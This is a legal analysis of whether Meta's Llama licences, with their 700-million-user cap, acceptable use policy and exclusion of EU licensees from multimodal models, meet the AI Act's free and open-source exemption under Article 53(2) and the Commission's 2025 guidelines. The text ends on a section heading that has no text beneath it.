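# Whether Meta's Llama licence qualifies for the AI Act's free and open-source exemption

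## What the AI Act exempts and what the Llama licence permits

The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of some AI models from documentation duties if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence". Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source, but its licence limits who may use them and for what. Does Llama qualify for the exemption?

Llama is a family of large language models from Meta. It is open-weight, meaning that developers who accept Meta's terms can download the weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented Llama 2 as open source when the company released it in July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). But Meta's current *Troubleshooting & FAQ* does not give a yes or no answer on whether Llama models are open source, and describes the terms as a "bespoke commercial license". Whether Llama qualifies for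 the exemption depends on the Act's own test, not on either label.

### The duties and the exemption

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats AI systems (applications such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool) separately from the general-purpose AI models that developers build into them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Commission's *General FAQ* summarises a rule of thumb from its July 2025 guidelines, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

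The provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Under Article 3, supplying a free model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity still counts as making it available, so a company cannot avoid the provider's duties by giving its model away.

Article 53(1), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models:

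- (a) to draw up technical documentation that covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory function for AI) and to national authorities;
- (b) to give information to downstream providers, meaning those who want to integrate the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties under the Act;
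- (c) to put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the reservations by which rights holders opt out of text and data mining;
- (d) to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Annexes to the Act set the minimum content of the first two. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technical documentation includes the model's intended tasks, any acceptable use policies, the release date and methods of distribution, the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format of inputs and outputs.

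A fifth duty applies only to providers from outside the EU. Article 54, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before they place a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answers to the AI Office alongside the provider or in its place. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

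The open-source exemption removes three of these five duties. Article 53(2) lifts the duties on technical documentation and information for downstream providers, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The general duty in Article 53(3) to cooperate with the authorities also still applies.

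Both provisions set the same conditions. The provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence, which lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. Both requirements must be met, so an open-weight model with thorough public documentation still falls outside the exemption if its licence is not free and open-source. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, which have capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

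The information a provider must publish to qualify for the exemption only partly replaces the technical documentation it no longer has to compile. Both include the model's architecture, for example. But Article 53(2) does not require the provider to publish the training process or the evaluation results, and an exempt provider does not have to document them for the regulator either.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act in several places. The European Commission marks amended passages in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026 but marks none in Article 53.

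These articles do not define "free and open-source licence" any more fully. The closest thing to a definition is in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation but are not rules themselves. Three recitals are relevant here.

Under Recital 102, a free and open-source licence lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software, data or model, or modified versions of it (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). A licence still counts if it requires users to credit the original provider and to respect identical or comparable terms of distribution. The recital mentions no other conditions, though it does not expressly rule them out.

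According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, AI components that a provider supplies for a price or otherwise monetises should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Monetisation includes paid technical support, other services related to the component (including those provided through a software platform), and the use of personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The rule does not apply to transactions between microenterprises, and putting a component on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

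The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains why the summary and the copyright policy are still required. Releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider complied with copyright law in using that data. Under the same recital, transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model from its obligations.

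All of this concerns models. Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI *systems* from the entire Act, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing, calls this exemption surprisingly limited because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems, or those that interact directly with people or show them AI-generated content.

### The terms of the Llama licence

Meta issues a new licence with each Llama release, and the older licences still govern the older models. "The Llama licence" is therefore a series of similar texts, and what is true of one can be false of another. Meta also edits the texts after publication, though the changes are not always substantive. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to companies' terms, shows that on 13 August 2026 Meta only replaced some web addresses in the Llama 3 licence.

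Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), the most recent version in the series, allows licensees to use, reproduce, distribute, copy and modify the "Llama Materials", and create derivative works from them, worldwide and without royalties. The materials include the trained weights, the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model, and the documentation. The grant is non-exclusive and non-transferable, and its wording is the same as in Llama 2. Licensees own the modifications they make. Those who pass the model on must include a copy of the agreement and a copyright notice. Anyone who uses the materials accepts the agreement by doing so, so its terms also apply to later users.

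Licensees in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and all others contract with Meta Platforms, Inc. This has some bearing on Article 54, which applies only to providers from outside the Union, but the company that signs a licence is not automatically the provider under the Act.

Meta can terminate the licence if the licensee breaches any of its terms, and the licensee must then delete the materials. The licence also ends for anyone who brings a lawsuit alleging that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

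#### The user cap

Under Section 2 of the agreement, a licensee must request a separate licence from Meta if the products and services of the licensee and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users. Meta may grant or refuse that licence "in its sole discretion", and the licensee may not exercise any of the rights in the agreement until Meta grants it.

Meta explains in its FAQ that the 700 million user cap counts people who use any of the licensee's internet services, software applications or hardware devices, whether or not these involve Llama. The count is taken only once per version, for the calendar month before that version's release. That month was June 2023 for Llama 2, released on 18 July 2023, and March 2025 for Llama 4, dated 5 April 2025. On this wording, a company that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights to the versions it already qualified for,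 and the cap affects it only from the next version Meta releases. The cap does not apply to a company that receives Llama from another licensee as part of an integrated end-user product.

#### Forbidden uses

The agreement incorporates an acceptable use policy, so breaching the policy breaches the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* groups the forbidden uses into five categories: breaking the law or violating others' rights, engaging in activities that risk death or bodily harm, intentionally deceiving others, failing to disclose an AI system's known dangers to its end users, and interacting with third-party tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes.

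Much of Meta's list of prohibited uses covers conduct that is illegal in most places, such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud, but the list also covers some lawful work. Under the heading of bodily harm, Meta forbids using Llama for military purposes, in the nuclear industry, or to operate critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. The FAQ gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid. An operator of critical infrastructure may still use Llama for work unrelated to running that infrastructure. Researchers, public bodies and others whose planned uses are prohibited can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

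Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* was already similar to the Llama 4 policy, which adds, among other things, a section on third-party tools and a ban on circumventing usage restrictions or safety measures, or enabling functions that Meta has disabled.

#### Attribution, naming and the use of outputs

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required a copy of the agreement and a notice file, but no attribution on the product itself. With Llama 3, Meta (2024) added two obligations. Anyone who distributed the model, or a product or service that used it, had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" prominently on a website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. Anyone who used Llama 3 to create or improve another AI model, and then distributed that model, had to begin its name with "Llama 3". Later versions shorten the two phrases to "Built with Llama" and "Llama".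 According to Meta's FAQ, a mention in the first few sentences of an about page is prominent enough, but a footnote on the last page of a four-page article is not.

The rule on outputs changed more. Developers often train one model on text produced by another. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted this by barring licensees from using the materials, or any output from them, "to improve any other large language model", apart from the Llama version in question and its derivatives. Meta's FAQ describes the ban as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", which is wider than the text of either licence. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* of July 2024 does not contain the ban, and the FAQ confirms that from that version on, licensees may use outputs to improve other models, with attribution.

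In place of the ban, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has a naming obligation that also covers models a licensee has trained on Llama's outputs. A developer who uses Llama to generate a synthetic dataset, trains an unrelated model on it and releases that model must start its name with "Llama". The developer does not have to display the "Built with Llama" notice if the new model contains no part of Llama. The naming obligation does not apply to a model that the developer neither distributes nor makes available to others.

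#### The exclusion of EU licensees

The last restriction is in the acceptable use policy, after the list of forbidden uses. It concerns the basic rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the models under Section 1(a) of the licence agreement. For any multimodal models in the release (those that handle images or other data as well as text), Meta does not grant these rights to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. End users of a product that incorporates such a model are unaffected.

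The clause appears in the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. It has no effect in Llama 3.3 because the only model Meta lists under that release is text-only, according to Meta's page *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*.

In its FAQ, Meta interprets the exclusion narrowly, according to where the licensee is based. A company based outside the EU may build a product on a multimodal Llama model, sell it in the EU and have developers in its EU office work on it. A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company may also use the model, but its EU affiliates may not take part in development or distribution. An EU resident who works directly for a non-EU company may use the model at work but not for personal projects.

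The following table sets the versions side by side.

| Clause | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 (September 2024 to April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User cap | 700 million, in the month before release | Same | Same | Same |
| Outputs to improve other models | Forbidden for other large language models | Forbidden for other large language models | Allowed, with "Llama" in the new model's name | Allowed, with "Llama" in the new model's name |
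| Notice on products | None | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Start of a distributed derived model's name | No rule | "Llama 3" | "Llama" | "Llama" |
| EU licensees and multimodal models | No exclusion | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded |

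## Competing definitions of open source

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, the best-known test of whether software is open source. MIT Technology Review (2024) describes the definition as widely accepted. The Initiative added a separate definition for AI in 2024. The Initiative cannot stop a company from calling a product open source, as Axios notes in *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), so its definitions affect Llama's legal position only if the AI Act's wording incorporates them.

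### The Open Source Definition

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), published by the Open Source Initiative, explains the definition's ten criteria for software licences. The program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to edit, and the licence must let people modify the program and pass it on. Criteria 5 and 6 concern who may use the program and for what purpose.

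Under criterion 5, a licence must not discriminate against any person or group. The Initiative applies this even to export controls. A licence may remind users that they have to obey such laws, but may not include the restrictions in its terms. Under criterion 6, a licence must not restrict the use of a program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. According to the annotations, this criterion is mainly meant to stop licensors from excluding commercial users.

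Some conditions are acceptable. For example, a licence may require a modified version to carry a different name so that users know whose work they are running.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The software definition does not fit AI neatly, because programmers write the source code of a conventional program, while a model's behaviour comes from weights that a computer calculates from training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody knew clearly which form of an AI system a developer would prefer to edit when the Initiative began work on the question. The Initiative assembled a group of about 70 researchers, lawyers, policymakers, activists and company representatives, some of them from Meta, and published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024.

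The Open Source Initiative based the new definition on four freedoms from the older free software movement: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, a developer must supply:

- the parameters, including the weights, on terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence;
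- "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer must provide data information, which is a description of everything used in training rather than the data itself, including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The FAQ distinguishes four classes of data. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and redistribute. They must say where to get data that is public but not open, or that others can buy. They need only describe in detail any data that they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records.

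Some critics consider this too weak. One expert in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* argues that a model is not open source unless everyone can freely obtain its training data. According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), an open-source network, the Free Software Foundation would call an AI application nonfree if its developers withheld personal medical data, though using it might be ethically excusable. Defenders of the compromise argue that a duty to publish all training data could force developers to break copyright law. All Things Open explains that EU law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them.

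Others find the definition too strict. The same slides record the objection that developers have made thousands of Llama derivatives without Meta's training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meet the standard. The models that passed the Initiative's trial of the definition were mostly research projects, such as Pythia and OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, although the Initiative does not treat these results as certifications.

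### The findings on Llama

Llama's licence fails the older, software definition of open source, regardless of the argument over training data. The Open Source Initiative said so in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its July 2023 statement on Llama 2. It objected to the user cap and the acceptable use policy, citing criteria 5 and 6 of the definition. The Initiative left open whether the term can apply to a language model at all, but argued that even if it can, Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

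In the statement, the Initiative also explains that it rejects limits on use, even well-meant ones, because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. Meta's policy restricts work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure that might greatly benefit society. The Initiative sees a problem even in a term that requires users to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

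The director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free software charity, concluded in 2023 that the user cap alone would be enough to disqualify the licence, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*. The same article quotes the licensing analyst Stephen O'Grady: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." The cap also seems to breach criterion 7, which the Initiative did not cite. That criterion requires that everyone who receives a program get the same rights without signing an additional licence.

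By early 2025 Meta had revised its terms several times, and the Initiative repeated its finding for the Llama 3 series in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It wrote that there was "no need to bring up" the new AI definition to judge these licences, and that Meta had been misusing the open-source label since before that definition existed.

The 2025 statement gets two details wrong. It says the EU exclusion covers anyone in the Union, but the clause covers only multimodal models and first appears in Llama 3.2. It also says all the earlier restrictions remain, although in July 2024 Meta dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Neither mistake affects the finding, because every version from Llama 2 to Llama 4 has the user cap and a list of forbidden uses.

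The Free Software Foundation evaluated the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025 and reached a similar conclusion. "This is not a free software license and you should not use it", it wrote, as Slashdot reported in *FSF* (2025). It objected that Meta uses the licence to claim powers that only elected governments should exercise, by making law. The Foundation has applied the same principle to "Responsible AI" licences, rejecting them too. These forbid a list of harmful uses and have a steering committee of academic volunteers, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

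The AI Act's exemption uses the phrase "free and open-source". The Free Software Foundation judges whether software is "free", and the Open Source Initiative judges whether it is "open source". The Llama licence fails both organisations' tests.

### Meta's defence of the label

Responding to the Initiative's 2024 definition, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that earlier definitions do not cover the complexities of today's fast-moving models. Axios also carried the remarks. Meta said it would keep working with the Initiative, and SiliconANGLE (2024) paraphrased the company as agreeing with the Initiative "on many things".

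Meta's argument about AI has some merit. The Initiative itself concedes that its software definition does not settle what a model's source code is, and the Free Software Foundation still disagrees with the Initiative about training data. But Meta's reply does not address criteria 5 and 6. The licence's restrictions on use by very large companies and on use in running a power grid raise the same question for a language model as they would for a spreadsheet. Meta could lift both restrictions and still keep its training data private.

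In its marketing, Meta has stressed what developers can do with the models. In January 2025 Llama's home page advertised "open-source AI models you can fine-tune, distill and deploy anywhere", according to a reader's comment on Slashdot. (Distilling a model means training another one on its outputs.) This is a looser sense of "open-source", close to "open-weight". Zuckerberg still used the term in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

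The AI Act itself may be one reason Meta calls Llama open source. The programmer Simon Willison found this theory credible in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (2025), since the Act favours open-source models without requiring the Initiative's approval. The evidence is thin, as Willison is not a lawyer and relied partly on a language model's summary of the Act. He also included O'Grady's counterargument that Meta was already stretching the term in 2017, with a custom licence for its React software.

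### Which definition the AI Act adopts

The Act cites neither of the Open Source Initiative's definitions. The one for AI appeared four months after the EU enacted the regulation in June 2024, so the Act cannot have adopted it. The software definition was much older, so the legislators could have cited it. Orrick concludes that the Commission has some flexibility in interpreting "open source".

On a broad reading, Article 53(2) sets its own test, under which the licence must allow "the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". The Llama licence allows all four to almost everyone. The article does not add "for any purpose" or "by any person", as the Initiative's definitions in effect do. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, similarly criticises the parallel exemption for AI systems, arguing that the lack of a precise definition encourages developers to build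 "openish" systems.

On a narrow reading, the legislators used "free and open-source licence" in its established sense. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, traces the exemption for models to late negotiations in which the drafters borrowed concepts from existing software licences. Recital 102 supports this reading because it describes users who can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that requires some of them to ask Meta first. "Freely" probably means more than "without payment", because Recital 103 deals separately with price and other forms of monetisation.

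The recital also refers to licences that let users "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" software, data and models. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software uses the same six verbs in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. That definition includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The recital expressly accepts two conditions, crediting the original provider and keeping the same or comparable terms, and both are standard in free software licences. Since the drafters mentioned even these, they would probably have mentioned a user cap if they had meant to allow it.

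The wording of Article 53(2) is less helpful, because part of it is redundant on either reading. If any licence that grants the four rights qualifies, the words "free and open-source" add nothing. If those words carry their established meaning, the list of rights is unnecessary, since every open-source licence grants them.

The narrow reading is stronger but not conclusive. Its best evidence is in a recital, which can guide the interpretation of the article but cannot add a rule to it. Even if the legislators had software licences in mind, they may not have meant to exclude every restriction on use, including those that a provider imposes for safety.

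Neither reading brings in the Open Source AI Definition's requirements on code and data, as a comparison shows.

| What the provider must publish | Open Source AI Definition | Exemption in Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes, as part of the code | Yes, as information |
| Training code | Yes, complete | No |
| Training data | Detailed information on all of it | Not a condition of the exemption |
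| Information on usage | No separate requirement | Yes |

Recital 104, as the European Commission reproduces it, confirms the difference on data, since even exempt providers must publish a summary of their training content. If the Act's definition of open source included full data information, exempt providers would hardly need a separate duty to summarise it. The summary is also less demanding than the Initiative's data information, because it does not have to enable anyone to rebuild the model. According to inno3, the template for the summary covers the types of content, the sources and the methods of collection, and for web data the crawler and the main domains.

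A model can therefore fail the Open Source AI Definition and still be exempt. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed the Initiative's trial, but its licence, the standard open-source software licence Apache 2.0, would pass under either reading of the Act. Llama's difficulty is its licence, because Meta publishes the weights under terms that the narrow reading excludes.

### The letter from 31 MEPs

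On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to settle the matter. Their letter to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), names Meta as an example of a large company that claims to be open source but restricts use to keep competitors out. Eighteen signatories were Socialists and Democrats, and the others included Greens, liberals and two members of the centre-right European People's Party.

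The MEPs urged the Commission to make clear that models with such restrictions cannot count as open source under the Act. They also complained that companies withhold code and information about training data, which makes it hard for smaller firms to check a model for bias, copyright problems or data protection risks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 agree with them at least on user thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*

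The MEPs overstated the exemption when they wrote that Parliament had decided that open-source AI systems "should be exempt from the AI act". For general-purpose models, the exemption removes only three duties. The separate exclusion for AI systems in Article 2(12) covers only those with minimal or no risk, which have no obligations under the Act anyway, as Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The letter also describes an open-source licence as one "without restrictions on user or use case". This fairly states the narrow reading, but the phrase appears in neither Article 53(2) nor Recital 102. The letter is weak evidence of what Parliament as a whole intended, because it came from 31 members a year after the vote.

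The other statement, that Meta does not let developers train other AI systems with Llama, was out of date. Meta had removed this ban with Llama 3.1, nine months before the letter, and kept only the naming obligation. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows the change in a line-by-line comparison. The MEPs may have relied on an old source, since they cite the Initiative's 2023 statement on Llama 2 for the view that such restrictions disqualify a model.

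The letter is also imprecise about the user cap. It claims that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama must negotiate a special licence, but a start-up that exceeds the cap after a version's release keeps its rights to that version.

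## The Llama licence tested against the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission supported the narrow reading in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Section 4.2 (paragraphs 76 to 92) explains when a model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

In paragraph 9 of the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that they do not bind providers, that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case will need its own assessment. But the Commission alone enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. For that reason the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), considers them valuable even though they are not binding.

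### The conditions for exemption

The Commission sets three conditions. The licence must grant four rights, the provider must not monetise the model, and the weights and certain information must be public. Under paragraph 78, a licence that lacks even one of the four rights is not free and open-source. The Commission defines them as follows:

- **Access** (paragraph 79): anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. A provider may take reasonable safety measures, such as verifying users, if these do not unfairly discriminate between people, for example by country of origin.
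- **Use** (paragraph 80): the provider does not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. The licence may contain only restrictions that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms.
- **Modification** (paragraph 81): anyone may alter the model, again without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution** (paragraph 82): people who have the model may pass it on, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the authors. They should also be able to release their modified versions on different terms, even proprietary ones.

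Paragraphs 80 and 82 seem at first to conflict, since a licence cannot both require modified versions to keep the same terms and let people choose their own terms for them. Slaughter and May thinks the Commission accepts both kinds of licence.

Llama probably meets the exemption's condition on publication, but its licence raises difficulties. Under paragraph 92 of the guidelines, the information on usage must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and should include the technical means of building the model into an AI system. Meta publishes the weights, the code for running the models, developer documentation, and model cards with details such as the supported languages.

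### The user cap

Paragraph 83 lists four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence: limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on distribution, separate commercial licences for specific uses, and "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds". The Commission's example of the last is a licence that requires additional licensing if monthly active users exceed a certain number, as Section 2 of the Llama licence does.

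Paragraph 86, on monetisation, fits the Llama licence less closely. One of its examples is a model that is free for academic use but requires payment for commercial use or for use over a certain scale. Llama is free for commercial users below the cap. Those above it need Meta's permission, but the licence does not mention a price, and Meta might grant permission free of charge or refuse it altogether. If Meta charged, the arrangement would resemble the Commission's example, but paragraph 83 applies whether or not it does.

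The cap applies only to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in March 2025, the month before Meta released Llama 4. A company with 750 million users that month has no rights under the agreement, even for an internal experiment, unless Meta grants it a separate licence. A start-up that had two million users has all the rights immediately and keeps them even if it passes 700 million two years later.

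The cap binds very few companies at any one time, so one could argue that a licence open to everyone else is free enough. Paragraph 77 of the Commission's guidelines lends this some support. It describes free and open-source licensing, in general terms, as using copyright to allow wide dissemination of the model and encourage further development, and Llama's licence allows very wide dissemination.

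But the more specific paragraphs make the argument hard to defend. The right of access belongs to "anyone interested", and paragraph 83 has no exception for thresholds that affect only a few companies. Those few also include Meta's rivals, and Fortune interpreted the clause in 2023 as a move to lock out companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent.

The cap also narrows the market for licensees far below it who want to distribute a modified Llama model. The start-up may sell the large company a finished application that contains Llama, because the licence makes an exception for integrated end-user products. But if the start-up supplies fine-tuned weights for the large company's engineers to build on, the large company would need a licence from Meta before using them.

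### The EU exclusion and personal data

The exclusion of EU licensees from multimodal models conflicts even more directly with the right of access. A company based in Lyon, whatever its size or intended use, may not use, copy, modify or distribute such a model.

Paragraph 79's reference to country of origin does not fit Meta's exclusion perfectly. The reference concerns safety measures such as user verification, and the exclusion depends on where a person is domiciled or a company has its principal place of business, which is not quite the same as origin. This hardly helps Meta, because the paragraph allows no restrictions on access other than safety measures, and Meta gives no safety reason for the exclusion in its policy. The exclusion does not cover text-only models, so the user cap is the more serious obstacle for Llama 3.3 70B.

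Personal data could also be a problem. Under paragraph 87, the Commission treats a model as monetised if people must provide personal data to access, use, modify or redistribute it. The only exception is when the data is processed strictly for the model's security, without any commercial or financial gain. The Llama 4 licence does not itself require developers to provide personal data, so the outcome depends on what Meta requests before a download and how it uses that information.

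Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of models that developers have downloaded, but does not explain how Meta handles data about the developers. A form that asked for contact details for marketing would fail the test in paragraph 87. Developers can also get Llama from hosts such as Hugging Face, which may add their own terms.

### Attribution, naming and outputs

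Most of Meta's attribution rules should pass. Paragraph 82 allows conditions that require licensees to credit the authors and keep their copyright notice, which covers the notice file and probably the "Built with Llama" display. Meta also requires licensees to include a copy of the agreement when they pass the model on. Paragraph 80 allows a licence to require the same terms on redistribution, but Meta's terms include the user cap and the forbidden uses, so these restrictions also bind each new recipient.

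The naming rule is harder to classify. It requires the name of a fine-tuned Llama model to begin with "Llama", which is an unusually prominent form of credit. But the rule also covers separate models trained on Llama's outputs, whereas paragraphs 80 and 82 of the guidelines concern the model and its derivatives, and the Commission does not discuss obligations attached to outputs. Developers who comply keep their right to use Llama, so this clause alone seems unlikely to decide whether the licence qualifies for the exemption.

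The older Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences ban using outputs to improve other language models, which is more clearly a problem for the exemption. The ban restricts use, is unrelated to attribution, and is hard to defend on safety grounds because it exempts models derived from Llama.

### The acceptable use policy

The list of forbidden uses is the hardest part of the licence to judge. It seems to fail under paragraph 80, which permits only restrictions on attribution and the terms of distribution. In paragraph 84, however, the Commission states that a licence "must generally permit use for any purpose" but may include specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

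Some of Meta's prohibitions would very likely meet the guidelines. The Llama 4 policy forbids activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons. The potential harm from these activities is enormous, and the reference to existing statutes makes the restriction fairly objective. The ban on using Llama to exploit or harm children protects fundamental rights and prevents almost no legitimate work.

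It is doubtful that the ban on operating critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery meets the guidelines. A language model that made mistakes while running a power grid could endanger the public, and Meta limits the ban to operation. But the ban applies however carefully a company tests and supervises the system. As Osborne explains, the AI Act classes certain AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk and requires their providers to take measures such as risk management and technical documentation, but does not forbid the systems. Meta would have to explain why a complete ban is proportionate when EU law allows such systems subject to regulation.

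Meta's ban on enabling "functionality disabled by Meta" is even harder to justify under the guidelines. Some disabled functions may be dangerous, but the ban also covers any that Meta disabled for commercial reasons, so it is neither specific nor necessarily related to safety.

All four prohibitions, including the one on weapons, would fail the Open Source Definition, because its sixth criterion allows no restrictions on fields of use. The Commission's guidelines are more permissive, so a "Responsible AI" licence that prohibits a short, well-justified list of dangerous uses might qualify for the exemption even though the Open Source Initiative would not call it open source.

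Meta's policy is harder to defend than such a licence because Meta handles requests for prohibited uses case by case. This is sensible in practice, but it means that access can depend on Meta's judgement of the applicant and not only on objective criteria. It also resembles another disqualifying example in paragraph 83, separate commercial licences for specific use cases, although Meta does not say that it charges for permission.

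The restrictions also lack an explanation, which is common in the industry. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, notes that developers choose many of the prohibited uses themselves. In the centre's 2023 survey of ten leading developers, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Paragraph 84 does not expressly require a provider to publish its reasons for a restriction, but a provider that has never done so will find it harder to show that the restriction is proportionate.

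Paragraph 78 suggests that one excessive prohibition would disqualify the whole licence, since a licence without a full right of use lacks one of the four rights. However, the Commission has promised case-by-case assessment, which leaves room for a more lenient outcome, particularly for a clause with little practical effect. The issue would become important if Meta removed the user cap and the EU exclusion but kept the policy.

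### The case against exemption

The user cap supports a short argument that does not depend on any of the doubtful clauses:

1. A provider is exempt only if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution (Article 53(2)).
2. Such a licence must grant these rights to everyone (paragraphs 78 to 82).
3. A licence that makes companies above a certain number of users obtain a further licence does not do so (paragraph 83).
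4. Every Llama licence from Llama 2 to Llama 4 contains such a clause.

The exemption therefore does not cover models released under these licences. The first premise comes from the Act and the fourth from Meta's texts, so anyone with a serious objection has to dispute the second or third.

One objection is that both premises rest on guidelines that do not bind the courts. If the Commission acted against Meta, the company could ask the EU courts to reject this interpretation, and they might. But Recital 102 would still support both premises. Until a court rules, Meta also has to plan around the Commission's view.

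The guidelines do not name Llama, or approve or reject any other licence by name. The European Commission's FAQ is equally general, requiring a "truly free and open-source license". Meta could point out that its user cap depends on a single count at release, whereas the example in paragraph 83 might suggest a threshold that companies cross as they grow. This distinction helps a start-up that grows after release, but a company with 750 million users at release still needs an additional licence because of its size.

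The strongest objection is that the Commission has added conditions on user thresholds and monetisation that are not in Article 53(2). A court that read the article broadly could hold that Llama's licence meets its wording.

The Commission's guidelines depart from the recitals in places. Recital 103 allows the use of personal data to improve a component's security, compatibility or interoperability, but paragraph 87 of the guidelines allows it only for security. Paragraph 84 is more lenient than Recital 102, because it allows restrictions for safety, which the recital does not mention.

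The Commission's rule on user caps, however, closely follows the recital. In Osborne's quotation, the words "also when" introduce the two conditions the recital accepts, on credit and terms of distribution, which suggests that a licence would ordinarily have no conditions. A court that applied the recitals strictly would therefore have more reason to reject the Commission's allowance for safety restrictions than its rule on user thresholds. If the court rejected that allowance, Llama would fail on its acceptable use policy as well as its user cap.

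### Legal commentary and developments since July 2025

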